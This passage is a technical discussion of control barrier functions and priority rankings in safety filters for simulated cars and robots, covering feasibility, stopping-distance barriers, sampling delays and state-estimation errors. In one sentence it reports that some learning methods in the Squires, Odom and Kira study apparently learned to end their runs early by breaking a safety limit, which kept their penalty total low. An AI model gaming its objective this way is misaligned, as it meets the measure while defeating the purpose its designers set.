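The mixture drove more smoothly than the hard version, with an average rate of turning of 0.14 compared with 0.80. It also stayed closer to the centre line, at an average distance of 1.03 compared with 1.40. In the sample trajectories, the hard version keeps to one side of the lane, while the mixture stays nearer the centre. However, the mixture's worst departure from the lane was slightly larger, so its better result depends on measuring time spent outside the lane rather than how far it strayed.

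This is awkward for a designer who wants a formal guarantee, because the mixture's guarantee is weaker. The difference probably matters little in this test, where the obstacles are at least 30 metres apart and the car rarely has to avoid both at once. In any case, Wong and colleagues claim only empirical safety for the driving task.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest later work is a method that Jia and How tested on a simulated delivery robot. The method adjusts short planned paths instead of steering and braking commands. When there are two levels, its correction resembles PoSafeNet's. It leaves an adjustment unchanged if the higher-ranked condition already holds, and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

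The condition caps the required improvement at a multiple of ‖∇g‖², where ∇g is the gradient of the higher-ranked cost, so it requires almost no improvement where changing the path barely affects that cost. This cap avoids the very large corrections that PoSafeNet's formula can produce, but the higher-ranked condition has no influence on the path where the gradient is zero.

### Three obstacles and a robot arm

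Wong and colleagues' other two experiments test feasibility more directly. In one, a wheeled robot faced three unranked obstacles and random disturbances of up to 10% of the size of its commands. The quadratic programs without slack stayed feasible in 78% of runs for DFBNet, 44% for BarrierNet and 35% for ABNet.

The expert in this experiment solved quadratic programs that enforced all three obstacle constraints at once. The constraints were therefore compatible along the demonstrated paths, and the failures must have occurred after the disturbances or the networks' own errors had moved the robot off those paths. A filter that always returns a command is useful in such states. ABNet may have done worst because it had five heads, each with a program that could fail.

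With slack, only DFBNet matched PoSafeNet in avoiding every obstacle, and only ABNet failed to train. BarrierNet without slack finished closest to the goal, at an average of 7.8 units away compared with 11.0 for the hard version of PoSafeNet, but it entered obstacles.

Wong and colleagues state that PoSafeNet kept a strictly positive safety margin in every run, but their results show a minimum of zero for the hard version, whose robot reached the edge of an obstacle's disc without entering it. The mixture's minimum was 1.63, so it again did better despite its weaker guarantee.

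The hard version of PoSafeNet was about 130 times faster than ABNet but ten times slower than the plain network. In this comparison, ABNet used quadratic programs, which are slower than the explicit formulas that replaced them in the version Xiao and colleagues published in 2025. Wong and colleagues used the quadratic programs because the comparison had three constraints and, according to them, the formulas cover at most two.

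The robot-arm experiment shows that a feasible program doesn't guarantee safety. BarrierNet and DFBNet found a solution at every step without slack, yet the arm broke its joint limits and entered the obstacle. One possible cause is that the arm moves between control steps without a new correction. Xiao and colleagues had attributed BarrierNet's remaining crashes in their driving test to this gap between steps, made worse by badly trained barrier constants.

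With slack, BarrierNet obeyed the joint limits but still entered the obstacle, while PoSafeNet avoided it. PoSafeNet's mixture also finished closest to the target, at 0.36 units, followed by BarrierNet with slack at 0.41 and the hard version at 0.53. ABNet's results without slack are of little use for comparison because its average squared error was about 10¹¹⁶, a sign that the simulation had broken down numerically.

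### Adding speed and centring

The driving comparison used only two levels. Wong and colleagues then completed their four-level hierarchy by adding speed limits below lane keeping, and lane centring below speed. They present the results as heat maps that colour the car's path by its distance from the centre line and its excess speed. With four levels, the car stays closer to the centre and drives more slowly, and it still avoids the obstacles and keeps to its lane.

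The paper has no table of results for this hierarchy, so it isn't clear how large the improvement is or how much it varies between runs. Wong and colleagues use the heat maps to illustrate how a designer can add preferences. The maps don't show how often each level gave way, or whether a lower level ever did so unnecessarily.

Giving centring its own level may also have less effect than expected. Centring and lane keeping limit sideways acceleration in the same direction, and centring has the tighter tolerance. Suppose the lane limit is 1 metre, the centring tolerance is 0.5 metres and all the barrier constants equal 1. If the car is on the centre line and isn't drifting, centring allows a leftward acceleration of at most 0.5 m/s² and the lane limit allows 1 m/s². Any command that satisfies the centring constraint therefore also satisfies the lane constraint.

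The filter corrects for centring first. On a straight road with the car parallel to the lane, the speed correction comes next and changes only the forward acceleration, so the lane correction after it changes nothing. The obstacle correction can then override centring and lane keeping together. With equal constants, adding the centring level therefore has much the same effect as narrowing the lane, which would also keep the car closer to the centre. Training could make the constants differ enough for the lane limits to matter separately, but the heat maps can't show whether it did.

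The speed level could also account for some of the improvement. For a given heading error, a slower car drifts sideways more slowly, so it has more time to correct its course. Testing the hierarchy with only one of the two new levels at a time would show how much each contributes.

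## A car with limited brakes: when the highest constraint cannot be met

A ranking decides which constraint yields, but it can't give a car stronger brakes. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 36 metres behind a stopped vehicle, and can brake at up to 6 m/s². Its top-ranked constraint is the headway barrier from adaptive cruise control,

h = D − 1.8v

where D is the gap and v the speed. Here h = 36 − 36 = 0, so the car is exactly on the edge of its safe set, where the barrier condition doesn't let h fall any further. Since h changes at the rate −v − 1.8a, the acceleration a must be at most −20/1.8, which means braking at 11.1 m/s². Reordering the constraints below this one doesn't change that number.

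Yet the car can avoid a crash. Braking at 6 m/s², it stops in 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres, with 2.7 metres to spare. The problem is the barrier, which requires braking at v/1.8 on the edge of the safe set. The car can brake that hard only at speeds up to 10.8 m/s, so above that speed the barrier is not a valid CBF against a stopped vehicle.

A barrier built from the stopping distance works at any speed:

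b = D − v²/(2 × 6)

With α(b) = b, the car must brake at 6(1 − b/v) or more. In the example b is 2.67, so the requirement is 5.2 m/s². On the edge, where b = 0, it is exactly 6 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. (The barrier lets the car stop at D = 0, so D should run to a point slightly short of the other vehicle.)

The formula also assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop, and the barrier is no longer valid. A designer can build the barrier for 4 m/s² instead, but the car will then keep the longer distance on dry roads as well.

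### Separate ranks for the margin and the crash

If the car brakes fully from the start, its headway shortfall grows to 7.1 metres, then shrinks, and the car stops without touching the other vehicle. If headway were the controller's only safety constraint, this successful stop would violate its most important rule. It makes more sense to rank the stopping-distance barrier highest and the headway constraint lower, where a slack variable can relax it.

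The order of the lower constraints then matters again. For example, the controller may also have a comfort limit of 2.5 m/s² on braking. If headway ranks above comfort, a strict controller brakes at the full 6 m/s², because more braking always reduces the headway violation. If comfort ranks above headway, it brakes at 5.2 m/s², the least that collision avoidance allows.

The same problem arises when a lost margin and a crash carry the same penalty. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, trained several learning methods on a simulated two-lane road, with a penalty of 1 for every time step in which the car broke a safety limit. Leaving the road or getting too close to the car in front ended the run, so it added only 1 to the total, while a run with a lesser violation could continue and add more. Some of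 the methods designed to keep the total penalty low appear to have learned to end their runs this way.

### Safe now, stuck a moment later

If the top constraint is a valid CBF and the controller always satisfies its barrier condition, the car stays in the safe set, where some available command always satisfies that condition. Lower-ranked preferences can bring the car to the edge of the set but not over it. A hard top constraint and a strict sequence of optimisations both give this protection. Successive projection gives it only if the car can carry out the final command without clipping it. Quadratic penalties don't give it, because they permit a small violation at every step, and just outside the edge the stopping-distance barrier requires braking at more than 6 m/s².

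The headway barrier gives no such protection. Suppose the car detects the stopped vehicle from far away and has a desired speed of 20 m/s. With α(h) = h, the filter starts slowing the car at a gap of 56 metres, and the required braking peaks at 5.3 m/s², which is just possible. With α(h) = 2h, the filter starts at 46 metres, and half a second later the required braking exceeds 6 m/s², even though the car has satisfied its highest constraint at every instant until then.

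The gentler α does not solve the problem in every case. From 25 m/s, braking peaks at 6.7 m/s², and if the stopped vehicle comes into view only at 40 metres, even a car at 20 m/s would have to brake at 8.9 m/s² immediately.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) describes the same failure in filters that look only one step ahead. It proposes a filter with recursive feasibility, meaning the filter can find an acceptable command at every future step.

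### A vehicle ahead and a wall beside

Two constraints can each be valid yet impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the car's centre must move 1.5 metres left to clear the stopped vehicle, as in the parked-vehicle scene, but a concrete wall leaves room for only 1 metre. If the car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it needs 0.87 seconds to move 1.5 metres, and at 20 m/s it travels about 17 metres along the road in that time. A collision barrier that relies on swerving can therefore let the car come within about 17 metres of the stopped vehicle. The wall barrier is also valid, because the car can satisfy it by driving straight on. But at 30 metres from the stopped vehicle, the car can no longer stop in time, and the wall prevents it from swerving far enough.

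If the boundary were a painted line, a ranking would solve the problem by letting the car cross it. *Safe and Feasible Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernabei, 2025) uses a slack variable to let a car cross a dashed line while overtaking. With a wall, a ranking only determines whether the car hits the wall or the obstacle. To avoid both, the car has to start braking at least 33.3 metres away.

Squires and colleagues prove a condition for combining barriers safely. In discrete time, a barrier condition has the form

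h(next) ≥ (1 − λ)h(now), with λ above 0 and at most 1

If one command satisfies the CBF condition for two functions, it also satisfies it for whichever is smaller. The minimum of several barriers is therefore a valid CBF if, in every safe state, a single available command satisfies the condition for all of them. A different command for each barrier isn't enough, which is why the wall and vehicle barriers don't meet this requirement.

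Adding a constraint can also make an invalid barrier usable. The headway barrier is invalid on its own but becomes valid with a speed limit of 10.8 m/s, because full braking then satisfies both constraints. Squires and colleagues describe a similar case in aircraft, where a minimum-speed barrier can fail in a climb too steep for the engine, but a limit on pitch prevents such climbs.

According to *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, early work merged several CBFs into one candidate without establishing whether any command could satisfy them all. Later proofs covered special cases, such as wheeled robots avoiding round obstacles. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a controller that calculates, at each step while the machine moves, how close the current constraints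 are to ruling out every command. It predicts this margin one step ahead for several possible accelerations and uses these predictions to choose the nominal command. But a car at 20 m/s needs 3.3 seconds to stop, so a warning one step ahead may come too late.

Another approach lets the optimiser adjust α along with the command. *SafeSpace* (2026) extends this idea to several constraints and shows that they can all hold at once under a condition it calls conjunctive compatibility. Adjusting α can help inside the safe set, but α(0) is zero by definition, so on the edge of the set the headway barrier would still require 11.1 m/s².

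### Always keeping a full stop in reserve

The filter that Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee designed keeps one manoeuvre available at all times: maximum braking to a standstill while steering along the centre of the lane. At each step it predicts this manoeuvre for every vehicle and finds the smallest margin B that each constraint would have along the way. It then accepts only commands that satisfy

B(next) ≥ (1 − λ)B(now)

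for every constraint. If the manoeuvre is safe now, carrying it out satisfies all these conditions at once, so the constraints never conflict. In the wall example, the filter would slow the car while it could still stop and would never rely on the swerve.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter with ten partly trained driving policies that crashed often. Up to 16 simulated vehicles, each able to brake at 6 m/s², shared a roundabout or an intersection. They tested each filter in 60 one-minute runs. The guarantee no longer holds when the braking manoeuvre would violate any of the margins.

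| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| One step ahead, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – |
| Best earlier one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 | – |
| Earlier braking-based filter, fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Accept the command or brake fully | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| New filter, approximate shapes | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
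| New filter, exact shapes | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

The one-step filters needed slack in 18% to 59% of steps, and each of their collisions followed a step in which the program had no solution without slack. Slack let the program return a solution but couldn't restore braking distance the cars had already used up. Looking ahead to a full stop mattered more than precise geometry. The one-step filter crashed even with exact vehicle shapes, while the new filter avoided all collisions with approximate shapes.

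In a second test, vehicles with the filter replaced 1,264 human-driven ones recorded on a German roundabout. There were no collisions over 115 km, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. The ride was much less smooth, with typical jerk about four times that of the human drivers. The filtered vehicles also tended to enter when the nearest circulating vehicle was more than 1.4 seconds away, whereas people waited for a gap of about 3.9 seconds. The filter has no rule about right of way, so a vehicle already on the roundabout sometimes had to brake for one coming in.

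Lower-ranked constraints could address both faults. Adding constraints for comfort and right of way below the conditions on B would not weaken the guarantee, as long as each command still satisfies those conditions. Xu and colleagues leave comfort for future work.

The guarantee also requires every vehicle to be automated and to broadcast its exact state and route without delay. The recorded scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists, who wouldn't cooperate with the filter. Lowering λ from its tuned value of 0.5 to 0.1 makes the filter more cautious, so it reacts earlier, but 15% fewer vehicles reach their exits per second.

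### One evasive manoeuvre for two lanes

Squires and colleagues use a similar reserve for a single car that can't control the traffic around it. The car's evasive manoeuvre is to brake at a fixed rate and steer until it is parallel to the road. The barrier value is the smallest safety margin along that manoeuvre, so a non-negative value means the manoeuvre would keep the car safe.

The controller combines barriers for the speed limit, the road edges and the lead cars in two lanes. The speed limit and road-edge barriers must always hold. The car must also meet one of three conditions: stay in the left lane at a safe distance from the lead car there, do the same in the right lane, or keep a safe distance from both lead cars and be free to change lanes. The safe distance is the 1.8-second headway plus the extra distance the car would need if both it and its leader braked to a stop. Because the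 car needs to meet only one of these conditions, a slow vehicle in one lane doesn't trap it there.

The override produced no safety violations in the simulated drives. Its simplest form replaces any unsafe command with the evasive manoeuvre. With this form, the learning system drove about as well as the best unconstrained method, perhaps because it learned to avoid triggering the override. It drove better with a version that searched for a safe command closer to the original, but training took three times as long.

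The main drawback is that the car must keep large gaps. It brakes at only 2.86 m/s² during the manoeuvre, so at the target speed of 70 mph (31 m/s) it needs 171 metres to stop. With the headway included, it has to stay about 227 metres behind a stationary vehicle in its lane. The proof applies only if lead cars never leave their lanes or brake harder than 2.87 m/s². A driver making an emergency stop could easily brake harder than that.

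### Approximating every safe future

Both filters are cautious partly because they check only one escape manoeuvre. Viability theory accounts for every possible manoeuvre through the viability kernel, the set of states from which some sequence of available commands keeps all the constraints satisfied forever. For straight-line braking at 6 m/s², the kernel is D ≥ v²/12. For a full vehicle model, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a car can't do it while driving.

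Bernabei's two controllers approximate the kernel differently. The first chooses the steering, then limits the acceleration so that the car can still respect its position and speed limits later. The second describes the car's motion in terms of its path and the path's derivatives, which reduces the vehicle model to a chain of simple integrations. It then checks emergency braking with a constant snap, the rate at which jerk changes.

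In simulation, the second controller braked earlier and more smoothly with the viability limit than with high-order CBFs alone. Without the limit, it commanded changes in braking that a real vehicle couldn't make, and the vehicle might not have stopped in time. Bernabei also tested the method on a small robot car, but describes these experiments as preliminary.

### Late checks and late brakes

The invariance theorem assumes that the controller satisfies the barrier condition at every instant, but a computer checks it only at intervals and holds the command in between. Suppose the controller uses the valid stopping-distance barrier with α(b) = 20b and checks every 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s with b = 1, the condition requires no braking. The car travels 2 metres before the next check, which reduces b to −1. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the stopped vehicle at 3.5 m/s.

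*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) bounds this loss using the lowest value that the left-hand side of the barrier condition takes during the interval. In the example, the left-hand side is zero at the check but falls to −40 by the end of the interval, so the bound guarantees only that b is at least −1.6.

A smaller α or more frequent checks would help. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) derives the longest safe interval between checks for a machine that controls its acceleration and avoids obstacles moving at constant velocity. The interval can be up to 0.62 seconds if both constants in the high-order condition equal 1, but only up to 0.03 seconds if both equal 20. Squires and colleagues mention an earlier aircraft simulation that needed 200 updates a second to avoid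 collisions.

Discrete-time conditions avoid the approximation, but *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) notes that they enforce safety only at the sampling times. The filter for connected vehicles has this limit. At 50 km/h a vehicle travels 1.4 metres between checks, while the required clearance between vehicles is 10 centimetres, so the theorem doesn't rule out contact before the next check.

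Brakes can also respond late. In the original example, the car travels 6 metres during a 0.3-second delay but has only 2.7 metres to spare, so it hits the stopped vehicle at 6.3 m/s. Alan and colleagues tested safety margins for such a delay on their truck. Two of them added almost the same following distance, about 4.7 metres, and both kept the required gap. But the guaranteed limit on the shortfall was 4.4 metres for one and 202 metres for the other, so a margin can perform well in tests even when its guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

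A priority order can't solve these timing problems because it affects only the command chosen at each check. However, ranking comfort and preferred speed low enough for the car to brake early can make a solution possible.

### Ranking on a wrong state

The filter also needs accurate estimates of the car's position and speed. If the estimated speed is 19 m/s when the true speed is 20 m/s, the filter underestimates the stopping distance by more than 3 metres. This error exceeds the room the car has left in the example.

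A position error can hide a conflict between constraints, so the filter never uses the ranking. In the first scene, the parked vehicle stood 1 metre to the right of the centre line, and the car had to stay 2.5 metres away from it. If the camera places the vehicle at 1.6 metres, moving 0.9 metres left seems enough, and the lane rule allows 1 metre. The filter finds a command that appears to satisfy both constraints, and the car passes 0.6 metres too close. Position errors were the main cause of the filtered car's crashes in the 2022 driving tests by Xiao and colleagues.

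One defence is to satisfy the barrier condition for every state the car might be in. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) describes these states as the estimated state plus or minus a known error. Suppose the estimate can be off by up to 2 metres in the gap and 1 m/s in speed. In the worst case, the car in the braking example is 34 metres away at 21 m/s and needs 36.8 metres to stop. The filter then requires braking at 6.8 m/s² and finds no solution, although the real car can stop in time.

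Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, report that earlier robust CBFs could cause infeasibility of this kind. Their method adjusts the robustness settings while the machine moves and merges several safety constraints into one. They demonstrated it on a tracked vehicle among obstacles. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that very large robustness settings also make the command fluctuate sharply when the state changes slightly.

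The size of the error may be unknown, especially when a neural network estimates the state. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that the usual robust guarantee covers only fixed, bounded errors. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) instead treats the barrier's value as random and adds a safety margin that grows with its standard deviation. This method still requires a realistic model of the noise.

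A designer can use the ranking to soften the allowance for error, by putting the barrier for the best estimate at the top and the worst-case version second, above comfort. In the example, the first barrier requires braking at 5.2 m/s² and the second at 6.8 m/s², so a strict controller brakes the car at its limit of 6 m/s², and the car stops in time if the estimate is right. If the true gap is only 32 metres, well outside the assumed error, the car brakes just as hard but collides at 4 m/s.
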